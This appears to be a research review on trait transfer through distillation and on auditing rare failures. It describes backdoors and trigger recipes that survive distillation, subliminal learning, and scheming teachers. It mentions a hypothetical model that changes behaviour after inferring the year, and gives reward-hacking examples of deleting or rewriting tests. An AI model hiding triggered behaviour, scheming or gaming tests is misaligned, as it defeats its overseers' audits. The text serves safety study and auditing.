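Developers know which rare cases they add to a training set, but a teacher can also have traits that nobody meant to copy and that its outputs may not reveal. In October 2026, Mansurov and colleagues compared how well two such traits survive distillation. The broad trait was knowledge of a benchmark that the teacher had trained on, and the conditional trait was refusing any request that contained a trigger.

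### A broad trait and a conditional one

The researchers used two teachers, a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters and a Gemma model with 4 billion. They distilled each into one student of the same size and one smaller student. The students learned through sequence or logit distillation, either on the teacher's answers to ordinary instructions or on lists of numbers the teacher wrote. Each of these four channels used 3,000 examples, which included no benchmark questions or triggered refusals.

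The table gives averages over the four students. GPQA and ARC-Challenge are sets of multiple-choice science questions, and the refusal results are for the trigger that transferred best.

| Measure | Before distillation | Sequence, numbers | Logit, numbers | Sequence, instructions | Logit, instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA score | 26.3% | 29.4% | 28.2% | 31.1% | 31.1% |
| ARC-Challenge score | 72.7% | 75.1% | 74.7% | 75.9% | 75.2% |
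| Triggered refusals | 0.8% | 1.1% | 5.0% | 1.1% | 57.5% |

On average, students gained benchmark knowledge through every channel, even when they saw only numbers. However, some of the gain didn't come from the teacher's benchmark training. The smaller Qwen student's GPQA score rose by 3.5 points when it learned from number sequences by a GPQA-trained teacher, and by 2.0 points when the sequences came from a clean teacher, which had not trained on GPQA. That difference is only three questions. The evidence from ARC-Challenge is stronger, because with number sequences alone, the student of the ARC-trained teacher scored 8.9 points higher than the student of the clean one. But the Gemma students' ARC scores hardly changed, and the researchers ran most conditions only once.

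Mansurov and colleagues attribute the contrast to how much of the teacher's behaviour each trait affects. Training on a benchmark slightly shifts the teacher's probabilities in many contexts, so almost any output carries some trace of it. A triggered refusal changes the outputs only when the trigger is present. Without triggered prompts, the sampled answers contain almost no evidence of the backdoor, whereas the full probabilities can reveal small changes that sampling misses.

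The choice of trigger made a large difference to logit distillation:

| Trigger | Refusals, logit on numbers | Refusals, logit on instructions |
|---|---|---|
| "BadMagic" | 7.6% | 21.5% |
| 86465 | 15.3% | 22.0% |
| 19152 | 11.8% | 23.1% |
| Several common words together | 5.0% | 57.5% |

The last trigger follows a recipe from *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025), which found that ordinary backdoors don't reliably survive distillation. The recipe combines tokens that are common in the text people use for distillation. The full combination rarely occurs by chance, but its parts occur often, and the teacher's probabilities after each part contain enough of the backdoor for a student to learn it. Similarly, the numeric triggers transferred better than the others when the training text was numbers.

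The teachers had learned one fixed refusal sentence. Some students also learned to refuse, but a search for that sentence found it in none of the students' answers. One of those students refused 85.5% of triggered requests, according to a language model that judged the meaning of each answer. An auditor who searched only for the teacher's sentence would have concluded that the backdoor had not transferred.

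### Triggers in the training data

In *Inherited or Learned?* (November 2026), Sumit, Rahman and colleagues tested what happens when some of the distillation prompts do contain the trigger, here the letters "tq". They distilled Qwen, Llama and Gemma teachers into smaller students of the same family, using 3,000 prompts and a loss that combined the teacher's text with its probabilities.

When the training data contained no triggered prompts, no student treated "tq" differently from six other two-letter strings. Sumit and colleagues counted only refusals that began with the exact target sentence, which may be why this result seems to conflict with the logit results of Mansurov and colleagues. By a similar measure, every student in the Mansurov experiment would also have appeared to lack the hidden trait.

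When 150 of the prompts ended with the trigger, the students learned to refuse, but not always because of the teacher. The researchers also trained control students without a teacher, using the same prompts with human-written answers and adding the refusal sentence to the answers for the 150 triggered prompts. The Llama and Gemma controls refused 87% to 93% of triggered requests. Only the Qwen student, the smallest at half a billion parameters, needed its teacher, refusing 95% of triggered requests after distillation and about 10% without a teacher. A developer who checks the teacher but not the prompts and answers could therefore still end up with a backdoored student.

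Distillation also narrowed the condition that set off the refusal. Gemma teachers that had learned the trigger at the end of a request still refused 44% to 89% of requests with "tq" in the middle. Their students refused only 10% to 14% of those, but refused 85% to 88% of requests with "tq" at the end, where it appeared in the students' training data. The Qwen teachers refused 99% of requests that ended in any of the six other strings, while their students refused 44%.

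### Subliminal learning

The number-sequence results are an example of subliminal learning, in which a student picks up a trait from outputs that seem to have nothing to do with it. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, describe the original experiments, which Alex Cloud and colleagues published in 2025:

1. The researchers instruct a model to love owls, which makes it the teacher.
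2. The teacher writes number sequences, and the researchers remove any that refer to the trait.
3. They train a fresh copy of the same model, without the instruction, on the remaining numbers.
4. They ask this student for its favourite animal, and it names owls more often than before.

Cloud and colleagues got similar results with code and written reasoning. The transfer worked mainly when teacher and student had started as the same model.

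They also proved a theorem about students that share a starting point with their teacher. Let Δ be the small change in parameters that turned the starting model into the teacher, and let *J* be the matrix that converts a small change in parameters into the resulting change in outputs on the training prompts. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference, its parameters move in the direction JᵀJΔ. The overlap between this direction and the teacher's own change is

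Δ · (JᵀJΔ) = |JΔ|² ≥ 0

So the student never moves away from the teacher's change, whatever the prompts are about. The argument holds only if the student and teacher start from the same parameters, because Δ describes a change to those parameters. In a model with different parameters, the same change could have a different effect.

The objection is that the theorem proves very little. It allows the overlap to be zero, which is roughly what most people would have expected from lists of numbers. It also covers only a single step on the teacher's unfiltered probabilities, whereas the experiments used many steps on sampled and filtered text. But it does rule out that imitating the teacher on numbers makes the student like owls less, which many people would have thought possible.

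The formula also fits the contrast between broad and conditional traits. The size of |JΔ|² depends on how much the teacher's training changed its outputs on the distillation prompts. For benchmark knowledge, that change may be small but widespread. For a backdoor, the change is close to zero on prompts without the trigger. The fit is imperfect, though. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites work in which backdoors did transfer subliminally.

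### Three explanations and where they disagree

One explanation, from Schrodi and colleagues (2026), is that hidden traits reach the student through divergence tokens, which occur where teachers with different traits would choose different next tokens. In their number sequences, leaving these tokens out of the training loss largely stopped the transfer. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) later found a smaller effect from leaving out the first divergence token in each example. This cut the measured transfer from 2.0 to 1.1 with 10,000 examples, but only from 8.5 to 7.1 with 60,000.

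Blank and colleagues find that an instruction to love owls acts much like a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to the model's internal activations. A student that trains on the teacher's outputs learns a similar vector. When the researchers reset the student's activations along that vector to their original values, over half of the acquired preference disappeared. The vectors also helped to predict which traits transfer. For four of 16 animals, adding the vector directly to the model never produced the preference, and none of those four preferences transferred through training on numbers either. Because the same vector is added in every context, it describes a broad trait much better than a trait that appears only after a trigger.

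*Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) examines how a student's shift towards a trait builds up during training. The researchers score each training example by how much higher its log-probability is under the trait-inducing instruction than under neutral ones. For examples that the teacher wrote, the average score equals a KL divergence, so it can't be negative. A single example's score correlates only weakly (0.05 to 0.27) with how far that example moves the student towards the trait, but the small effects add up over 200 training steps. When the researchers trained separate students on low-scoring and high-scoring groups of examples, the correlation rose to between 0.77 and 0.85.

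They also used this account to build a defence. During training, they measured the student's drift towards the trait and added a penalty whenever it left a permitted range. With a teacher that gave malicious answers, the defence cut the share of malicious answers from the student from 29.55% to 6.45%, but slightly reduced accuracy on the main task. It requires the developer to know which trait to measure.

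These explanations are mostly compatible, since they describe different stages of the same process. Researchers disagree more sharply about what subliminal learning requires. Blank and colleagues concluded that it needs an adaptive optimiser, which adjusts the training step size separately for each parameter. They also found it only with LoRA, which saves compute by training a small set of added parameters and leaving the originals unchanged. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found it without either, in a model with 160 million parameters. They needed a much higher learning rate, which may be why others had missed it. They also could no longer detect a link between steering and transfer after accounting for the strength of each teacher's preference.

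Tang and colleagues also showed that the teacher and student don't need to share a starting model, although it helps a lot. They counted a run as a success if the student gave the target animal a higher probability than any control student did. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of runs succeeded, with a median increase of 35 percentage points. When the two had different starting parameters and had seen their pretraining data in a different order, 19% succeeded, with a median increase of 0.8 points.

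Part of the signal in these small models came from how often each number appeared. When the researchers replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers that had the same frequencies, 40% to 92% of the transfer remained. In a second family of models, only 5% to 36% remained. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, found that adding random noise to the parameters of both teacher and student increased the transfer, by a factor of 1.9 in a Gemma model. They take this as evidence that the signal depends on structure in the parameters that has no meaning of its own. No single explanation yet accounts for all of these results.

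### Traits that cross between model families

Number sequences are an artificial case, and developers usually distil from useful answers. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) tested whether a trait can pass from one family of models to another through correct answers to science questions. They trained one Qwen3 teacher to accept a risk of harming people when that helped it reach a goal, and another to avoid such risks. They kept only questions that both teachers could answer correctly, and the training data contained no harmful requests or refusals.

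In a test that made each student choose between its goal and human safety, the students followed their teachers:

| Student | Avoided harm, harm-accepting teacher | Avoided harm, harm-avoiding teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.0% | 58.7% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 28.1% | 51.5% |

The trait was hard to remove from the data. About 2% of positions were divergence tokens, and leaving them out narrowed the gap from 27.7 to 19.6 points for the Qwen student and from 23.5 to 9.5 for Granite. A gap also remained after another model paraphrased every answer. On-policy distillation produced a smaller gap of 7 to 9 points. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) also found that misalignment can transfer through on-policy distillation.

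Training the students afterwards to prefer safer answers raised both groups' scores but did not make them equal. The Qwen student of the harm-accepting teacher then avoided harm in 39% of cases, compared with 52% for a student whose teacher had neither trait.

The effect was weaker with Mistral teachers, and one of their three students showed almost no difference. Students' willingness to answer harmful requests didn't consistently depend on which teacher they had, so a standard refusal test would have missed the change. The trait studied here is a tendency that affects many decisions, so these results don't show whether a failure that occurs once in 10,000 outputs would pass between model families in the same way.

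### Trustworthiness after distillation

A student can also become less trustworthy without inheriting a bad trait from its teacher. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) distilled models on harmless instructions and found that they complied with harmful requests more often afterward. On one benchmark, a Gemma student's compliance rose by 35 percentage points. The increase was smaller when the training text left out the special formatting that marks a chat.

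Other measures show both better and worse results for distilled models. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compared distilled reasoning models with ordinary instruction-tuned ones. On harmless prompts, the distilled models gave stereotyped answers 10.5% of the time, compared with 4.9% for the instruction-tuned models. Under one attack, the distilled models leaked private information in 49.7% of cases, compared with 96.5% for the instruction-tuned models. The distilled models also refused more requests.

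*Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models* (Shubham, Vyas and colleagues, November 2026) argues that distillation can reduce truthfulness and ethical judgement even when ordinary scores hold up. Examples that exercise these qualities may be scarce in the training data, and a small student may use its limited capacity on more common patterns. The paper's repair method needs neither the teacher nor the original data. It adjusts the student's parameters once to favour better answers over worse ones, while limiting how much the student's predictions change on some unrelated text.

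The researchers scored students by the log-odds of worse answers over better ones. The repair improved this score by 5% to 9% for ethics and by 2% to 6% for truthfulness. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by at most 1.6%. The gains were modest and the models were small, with at most 1.2 billion parameters. The researchers compared each repaired student with the same student before repair, not with its teacher, so the results don't show how much trustworthiness the students lost in distillation or how much of it the repair recovered.

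### Distilling to leave a trait behind

If some traits fail to transfer, developers might use distillation to remove them. Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, makes this argument about a hypothetical powerful model that might be scheming, meaning that it pursues its own goals while pretending to cooperate. A developer would train a weaker, trusted model to imitate carefully selected outputs from the powerful one.

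The argument depends on the developer having more choice of tasks when training the student than when training the strong model. To make the strong model capable, they may have needed tasks on which it learned to cheat for reward, and that cheating may have led to scheming. Once the strong model exists, the developer can have it demonstrate its skills on tasks where it doesn't cheat, filter out the remaining bad examples and train the weaker student on the rest. If the cheating caused the scheming, the student might learn the skills without the scheming.

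Greenblatt calls such techniques mildly to moderately promising, and describes several ways this one could fail:

- Some bad examples may be too subtle to filter out. The teacher might sabotage research in ways that no reviewer notices, or plant harmful data deliberately.
- The examples may all be harmless and still contain enough information about the teacher for training to recreate its internal structure, including the misalignment.
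- The original cause may still be there. For instance, training any sufficiently capable model to perform well might tend to produce a schemer.

Subliminal learning makes the second of these a practical concern, especially because the cheapest version of the plan distils the teacher into its own base model.

The evidence is better for removing capabilities. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) started with models that had learned both English and Korean, and used standard unlearning methods to suppress the Korean. A little training on Korean text quickly brought it back. They then distilled the suppressed models into students with random starting parameters. These students kept the English and relearned Korean much more slowly, in some cases almost as slowly as a model that had never seen Korean. The results were similar for arithmetic, where multiplication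 and division were the unwanted skills.

Another of their experiments shows why outputs alone are a poor guide to hidden capabilities. They trained two students to imitate a model that had never seen Korean. One student started from random parameters and the other from a model that already knew Korean. Both learned to match the teacher's outputs almost perfectly, but the student that had started out knowing Korean relearned it much faster than the other learned it.

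Starting from random parameters takes a lot of computation, so the researchers also tried damaging the suppressed model with noise and then repairing it through distillation. At the strongest setting, the resulting model resisted relearning as well as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, with 60% to 80% of the computation. A commenter on the paper's forum post, *distillation robustifies unlearning*, objected that the method is close to ordinary data filtering, with the suppressed model used as the filter.

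Lee and colleagues tested a model's capabilities, whereas Greenblatt is worried about its tendencies. The teachers in Lee and colleagues' experiments had also stopped showing the unwanted skill, and the most resistant students were trained from scratch. A scheming teacher would still have its goals, and distilling it into its own base model would recreate the conditions in which subliminal learning works best.

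*Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (Prasanna, Tay and Westover, 2026) tested Greenblatt's idea more directly, using a preference for an animal as a stand-in for misalignment. Two methods kept most of the student's gains in mathematics while transferring much less of the preference. One was inoculation prompting, which adds a request for the unwanted trait to the training prompts so that the student is less likely to adopt it by default. The other used fewer distinct examples and repeated each one more often, keeping the total amount of training the same. The second method may not work for every kind of distillation. In the on-policy experiments of Tang, Anand and Paulo, a few hundred texts, each used many times, transferred about 90% as much of the preference as 20,000 did.

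### Checks to run

The most useful control is a second student distilled from a clean teacher, with the same prompts, starting model and settings. A natural choice for the clean teacher is an earlier version of the original, from before the suspect training. Without this control, a developer could mistake the general loss of safety from fine-tuning for something the student inherited. Each condition needs several runs because students of the same teacher can differ by chance. If the prompts or answers could have been tampered with at their source, the developer can also train a student without any teacher to check whether the data alone can produce the trait.

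The test prompts also have to create the condition that the developer suspects. To check for a trigger, testers should try it at the beginning, middle and end of a request, along with similar harmless strings. To check for a broad tendency, they should pose decisions in which the tendency would matter, since refusal tests may miss it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) found that an acquired preference weakened or vanished when the system prompt (the standing instruction a model receives before the user's message) differed between training and testing, so testers should use both the training system prompt and the one planned for release. The number of test outputs needed depends on the failure rate under these conditions, which may be far higher than the overall rate.

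Distilling the suspect teacher into a third student with a different base model helps show how the trait was transferred. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that subliminal transfer is most consistent between models with the same origin, but can also occur between models with different origins if the prompts cover a wide range of subjects. The absence of the trait in the third student is therefore weak evidence that the teacher lacks it.

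| Suspect teacher, same base model | Clean teacher, same base model | Suspect teacher, different base model | Likely source of the trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | Present | The prompts or the training method |
| Present | Absent | Present | The teacher, through content or habits that other models can learn |
| Present | Absent | Absent | The teacher, through a signal that depends on the shared base model |
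| Absent | Absent | Absent | No transfer, or a test that never created the condition |

To interpret the last row, the developer should give the same test prompts to the suspect teacher. If the teacher doesn't show the trait either, the prompts probably didn't include the condition that triggers it, and the students' clean results are no evidence that the trait failed to transfer.

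## Measuring the student's failure rate against the teacher's

A developer who knows the teacher's failure rate still has to measure the student's. Distillation can remove a rare failure or make it far more common, even when the two models' scores match and the KL between them is small. The retention assumption, as Wang calls it, is the contrary belief that a student with its teacher's score has also kept its other relevant abilities. To find out how a failure's rate changed, the developer has to test both models on the same kinds of prompt with the same settings.

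### How many outputs a comparison takes

Suppose the teacher fails once in 10,000 outputs and the student twice. An auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference (the power of the test), and at most a 5% chance of reporting a difference between two models that fail equally often (the significance level). If each model gives *n* independent outputs, the standard formula is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × ( p(1 − p) + q(1 − q) ) / (q − p)²

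where 1.96 and 0.84 are the numbers of standard errors that correspond to the 5% level and 80% power. Here it gives

7.85 × 0.0003 / 0.0001² ≈ 235,000 outputs from each model

The auditor can then expect about 24 failures from the teacher and 47 from the student. Other differences need very different sample sizes:

| Student's failure rate, if the teacher's is 1 in 10,000 | Outputs from each model | Expected failures, teacher and student |
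|---|---|---|
| Never fails | 79,000 | 8 and 0 |
| 0.5 in 10,000 | 471,000 | 47 and 24 |
| 1.1 in 10,000 | 16.5 million | 1,650 and 1,810 |
| 1.5 in 10,000 | 785,000 | 78 and 118 |
| 2 in 10,000 | 235,000 | 24 and 47 |
| 10 in 10,000 | 11,000 | 1 and 11 |

The formula is unreliable when one model has almost no failures, so the top and bottom rows come from exact Poisson probabilities instead.

With only 10,000 outputs from each model, a student that fails twice as often as its teacher will produce no more failures than the teacher in 39% of audits. If the auditor already knows the teacher's rate accurately, about 100,000 outputs from the student are enough to detect a doubling. Giving both models the same prompts also helps when the failure depends on the prompt, because each model then gets the same number of prompts that can trigger the failure.

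### When the judge makes mistakes

Few auditors can read 470,000 outputs, so they usually have another model judge them. Suppose the judge catches every failure but also flags one good output in 1,000. If the model being tested fails once in 10,000 outputs, about nine in ten of the judge's flags will be false. The same problem occurs when a grader collects rare cases for training.

False flags also make two models harder to tell apart. In the comparison above, the judge would flag about 11 in 10,000 of the teacher's outputs and 12 in 10,000 of the student's. Distinguishing those rates takes about 1.8 million outputs from each model, nearly eight times as many as with a perfect judge. The auditor could subtract the judge's false-positive rate, but only if they know it precisely. A test on 100,000 good outputs would produce about 100 false flags, with a standard error of 10. That error is one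 in 10,000, as large as the teacher's true failure rate.

The judge may also wrongly flag good outputs more often for one model than for the other. If it flags 1.0 in 1,000 of the teacher's good outputs and 1.1 in 1,000 of the student's, perhaps because the student writes more clumsily, a student with the same true failure rate as the teacher will seem to fail twice as often.

The simplest remedy is for people to check every flag. With 235,000 outputs from each model, that means reading about 260 flags for the teacher and 280 for the student. Failures that the judge misses are harder to find because they are scattered among the unflagged outputs. To estimate how many it misses, the auditor can plant known failures and count how many the judge catches. The planted failures should vary in wording, since the student models in Mansurov and colleagues' study refused triggered requests without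 ever using the teacher's refusal sentence.

### Importance sampling

Plain sampling becomes too expensive when a failure is much rarer than one in 10,000, or when the auditor wants a separate failure rate for each of several hundred prompts. Importance sampling reduces the cost by drawing outputs from a different model, called the proposal, that fails more often. Each failure then counts for less, in proportion to how much more likely the proposal was to produce it:

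q ≈ (1/n) × Σ f(yᵢ) · Q(yᵢ) / R(yᵢ)

Here y₁ to yₙ are outputs drawn from the proposal, Q(y) and R(y) are the probabilities that the student and the proposal give to output *y*, and f(y) is 1 if *y* is a failure and 0 otherwise. The estimate is correct on average as long as the proposal can produce every failing output that the student can.

Suppose the student fails once in 10,000 outputs. The proposal fails in half of its outputs and produces each kind of failure in the same proportions as the student. Every failure then has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. A run of 500 outputs contains about 250 failures, so the estimate is

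250 × 0.0002 / 500 = 0.0001

with a relative standard error of 4.5%. Plain sampling would need five million outputs to be that accurate.

A proposal that rarely produces one kind of failure does much worse. Suppose half of the student's failures delete a test and half rewrite the test so that it always passes. The proposal deletes tests in nearly half of its outputs but rewrites them only once in 10,000. About 95% of runs with 500 outputs will contain no rewritten test, and their estimate of the failure rate will be one in 20,000, half the true value. In the other 5%, a single rewritten test has a weight of 0.5, which raises the estimate to about one in 950. The average over many runs is correct, but an auditor who does one run will probably get an estimate that is too low.

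### The sample size that importance sampling needs

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, proved that the number of samples needed for a rare event is roughly

n ≈ exp( KL(Q_F ‖ R) )

where Q_F is the student's distribution over its failing outputs alone. For a failing output *y*, Q_F(y) equals Q(y)/q. Sample sizes far below this threshold are too small and sizes far above it are enough, provided that the logarithm of Q_F/R is about the same for most failures.

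In plain sampling, the proposal is the student itself. The ratio Q_F/R is 1/q for every failing output, so the KL is ln(1/q) and its exponential is 1/q. For a failure rate of one in 10,000, that is 9.2 nats and 10,000 samples. For the well-proportioned proposal above, the ratio is 2 for every failure, so the threshold is two samples. These are the sample counts at which the estimate begins to work, and an accurate estimate needs many times more.

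Long outputs are difficult because the threshold grows exponentially with the KL. If the proposal differs from the student's failing outputs by 0.02 nats per token, the KL over 500 tokens is 10 nats, and the threshold is about 22,000 samples. That is more than plain sampling needs for a failure rate of one in 10,000. A good proposal therefore has to make failures common while changing very little else.

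The example with rewritten tests shows why the proviso matters. Its KL is 4.3 nats, which would put the threshold at about 70 samples, yet a run of 500 samples usually gives the wrong answer. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact condition for the estimate to converge: *n* must become much larger than the ratio Q_F/R for nearly all of the student's failures. The ratio for a rewritten test is 5,000, and half of the failures are rewritten tests, so the auditor needs far more than 5,000 samples. For plain sampling, the same condition requires *n* to be much larger than 1/q.

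An auditor can seldom calculate these thresholds, because that requires knowing all the student's failures in advance. A common substitute is to estimate the variance from the sample and stop sampling when it is small. Chatterjee and Diaconis proved that this check is unreliable, since it can pass at a sample size that doesn't depend on how hard the problem is. In 95% of the runs above, all 250 or so failures have the same weight, so the estimate looks very precise.

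They suggest instead checking that the largest weight averages only a small share of the total, say 1%, over repeated runs. They also give an example in which that check doesn't work, and most runs in the test-rewriting case would pass it. Trying several different proposals as well is safer. If their estimates differ by more than chance would explain, at least one proposal is probably missing a kind of failure.

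### Harmful answers that appear only after many attempts

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, applied importance sampling to language models. To show how much a single answer can miss, they first gave five safety-trained open models 313 harmful requests, without trying to trick them into complying. For each request, they compared one greedy answer with 10,000 answers sampled at temperature 1.

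| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The right-hand column is sensitive to the judge's mistakes. A judge that wrongly flags one answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer to 63% of requests even if the model never gave a harmful one. The low figure for Olmo-3-7B suggests that the judge used here made fewer such mistakes, at least on that model's refusals. If its false-positive rate was the same for every request, that rate was at most about one in 50,000.

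Angell and colleagues built a proposal by steering the model's internal activations. They found the direction in which the activations for harmful and harmless requests differ, then partly removed it so that the model refused less often. They could keep the proposal close to the original model by letting the steered version write only the first few tokens, or by mixing the two models' probabilities at every token. They chose the settings that minimised KL(Q_F ‖ R), estimated on a tenth of the requests.

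The resulting estimates generally agreed with plain counts from 10,000 answers but required 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Angell and colleagues report that they estimated probabilities near one in 10,000 from 500 samples. They had similar success with sycophancy and hallucination, each tested on 20 leading questions.

The evidence is weaker at one in 10,000 than at higher rates, because 10,000 answers contain only one such failure on average. The researchers also left out requests for which they counted no failures. At a true rate of one in 10,000, that would remove 37% of requests and raise the average count by 58%. Some of their estimates, such as five in a trillion for one request to Phi-4, are far too low to check by counting.

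The method needs the model's weights to steer the model and to compute the probability of each output. A developer has the student's weights but may not have the teacher's, in which case they have to use importance sampling for the student and a plain count for the teacher. If the teacher's interface returns the probability of each token it generates, the developer can also use the teacher as the proposal. They run the student over the teacher's known failures and weight each one by Q/P, the student's probability for that output divided by the teacher's. This can show whether the student has kept those failures, but it can't reveal new ones.

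The failure rate for one wording of a request can also be a poor guide to the rate for another. Angell and colleagues had a model rewrite 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. They estimated that Phi-4 gave a harmful answer to one question about spreading xenophobia about once in a million attempts, but to one rewritten version of it 19% of the time. An auditor who measures only a few fixed prompts could miss most of the risk, even if each measurement is accurate.

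### Sequential simulation with access to text alone

*RareTrap*, a method from Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, needs only prompts and responses. It reaches a rare event through a series of more common ones. In their tests, the event was a response of at least 20,000 tokens, or one that repeated itself almost completely. The procedure is as follows:

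1. Draw 200 random numbers and convert them into a prompt of 40 tokens, using the token representations of a small model called the surrogate. Repeat this until there are 1,000 prompts.
2. Send the prompts to the model under test and measure how long or repetitive each response is.
3. Keep the 100 most extreme cases. Make small random changes to their numbers to produce 900 new prompts, accepting a change only if the response is still at least as extreme as the cutoff.
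4. Repeat the selection until at least a tenth of the current cases reach the target.

Each selection multiplies the probability by 0.1. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the cutoffs were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens, and about a third of the final cases reached 20,000. The estimated probability was therefore

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 = 0.000335, or about one in 3,000

This took 3,700 responses, in which plain sampling would have found about one case.

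Eshra and colleagues emphasise that their method can work with as few as 200 evaluations. That was enough only when at least 20 of the first 200 prompts caused the behaviour, as happened in 16 of 40 tests on open-weight models. In those tests the behaviour wasn't rare, and the estimate came from simply counting how often it occurred. Tests where the behaviour was less common took 1,900 to 3,700 evaluations.

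The probabilities describe prompts made by converting random numbers into tokens, so they don't measure how often a model fails in deployment. Changing the surrogate changed some estimates by up to two orders of magnitude. One of NVIDIA's Nemotron models produced an overlong response to 54.5% of prompts built from its own token representations, but to 0.9% of prompts built from those of a small Qwen model. Eshra and colleagues call the results "controlled reference measures", and an auditor can still use them to compare a teacher and a student, as long as both receive prompts from the same surrogate.

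The method suits failures that can be reached through intermediate steps. A response can grow gradually from 1,000 tokens to 20,000, so each selection brings the prompts closer to the target. A backdoor that responds only to an exact trigger gives no partial signal, so the procedure would have nothing to select. In four comparisons with plain sampling, the method's average estimates fell within the 95% intervals for the plain counts. Eshra and colleagues make no claim about its accuracy at much lower probabilities.

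### Forecasts from smaller samples

An auditor can also measure common cases and extrapolate to rarer ones. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) start with the probability that each prompt in a small test produces the unwanted behaviour. Most of these probabilities are tiny, but the largest tend to increase regularly as the number of prompts grows. If *s* is the probability for the riskiest of *n* prompts, they assume that −ln(−ln s) rises in a straight line with ln n. They fit the line to the ten highest values in the test and extend it to larger *n*.

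In practice, the exponent of the highest failure probability shrinks by a constant factor for each tenfold increase in prompts. Suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts has a failure probability of 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest of 1,000 has one of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and shrinking it by a third again at each step gives forecasts of about 10^−2.7 for 10,000 prompts and 10^−1.8 for 100,000. An auditor who tested 1,000 prompts would probably have seen no failures, but should expect the riskiest of 100,000 prompts to cause the failure about once in 60 attempts.

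Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models with requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual risk. In a wider set of tests on the single riskiest prompt, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten, and 34% were too low. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the prompts rather than only the riskiest ones, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

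Most of these tests used the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which a single pass through the model can compute. The researchers did not test what happens when users' prompts differ from the test prompts, and their largest extrapolation was by a factor of 1,000. A line fitted to ten points also depends heavily on which prompts were sampled.

The forecasts work only if the riskiest prompts follow the same trend as the others, and a backdoor breaks that assumption. If its trigger occurs in one prompt in 10,000, a test of 900 prompts will probably not include it, and in that case the trend in those 900 will show no sign of the backdoor.

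### Estimates from the model's internals

All these methods depend on producing the failure or milder versions of it. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes estimating a failure's probability from the network's internal structure, without finding a prompt that causes it. For example, a failure might require 20 internal features to be active at once. If each is active on one input in 100, independently of the others, the failure has a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰. No practical amount of sampling would find it, but an auditor who understood the network could calculate its probability from how often each feature is active.

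The main motivation is the risk of a model that behaves well until it detects some condition that testers can't imitate. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) gave the example of a model that changes its behaviour once it infers that the year is 2032. Testers might fail to write a convincing prompt from that year, but the model would still contain the check for it.

Experiments so far have used much simpler cases. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, defined the failure as a model choosing one particular next token. Their models had one to four layers, and the prompts consisted of independently drawn tokens. The true probabilities were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and each method could use roughly as much computation as 100,000 runs of the model.

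The best method based on model internals split each final activation into two parts, then recombined parts from different prompts. This turns *n* prompts into *n*² combinations, some of which produce the target token even if none of the original prompts did. The method beat plain sampling but did worse than importance sampling over prompts. The recombination is accurate only if the two parts are independent, which is not guaranteed.

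Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, question how much that ranking means. Importance sampling over prompts often found no failures for the rarest tokens and so estimated zero. Wu and Hilton had adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a real auditor wouldn't have. Parulekar and Liu's own method applies sequential simulation to internal activations instead of prompts. When overestimates and underestimates counted equally, it beat the recombination method on two of three models and roughly tied on the third. Recombination could do better when underestimates counted much more, because it tends to overestimate.

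Hilton's group has since turned to theoretical work on networks with random parameters. He expects trained networks to be much harder, because an estimate would have to account for all the structure they have learned. A developer can't yet use these methods to audit a full-sized student.

### An audit in order

An audit can combine these methods in the following order:

1. **Define the test in advance.** List the failures, the prompts, the temperature and the system prompt, and decide how large a difference between teacher and student would matter.
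2. **Test the judge.** Measure its false-positive rate separately on each model's good outputs, and use planted failures to find out how many it misses.
3. **Try the suspected conditions.** Give both models prompts with possible triggers, uncommon languages and difficult decisions, where a failure may be common enough to measure with a few hundred outputs.
4. **Sample ordinary prompts.** Collect the number of outputs that the comparison requires, using a different prompt for each if possible, and have people check every flag. Recent user conversations are the best source, as in Deployment Simulation.
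5. **Estimate what is too rare to count.** Use importance sampling on the student with several proposals, after checking that the method agrees with plain counts for a more common failure. For a failure that develops by degrees, sequential simulation can compare the student with a teacher that gives only text.
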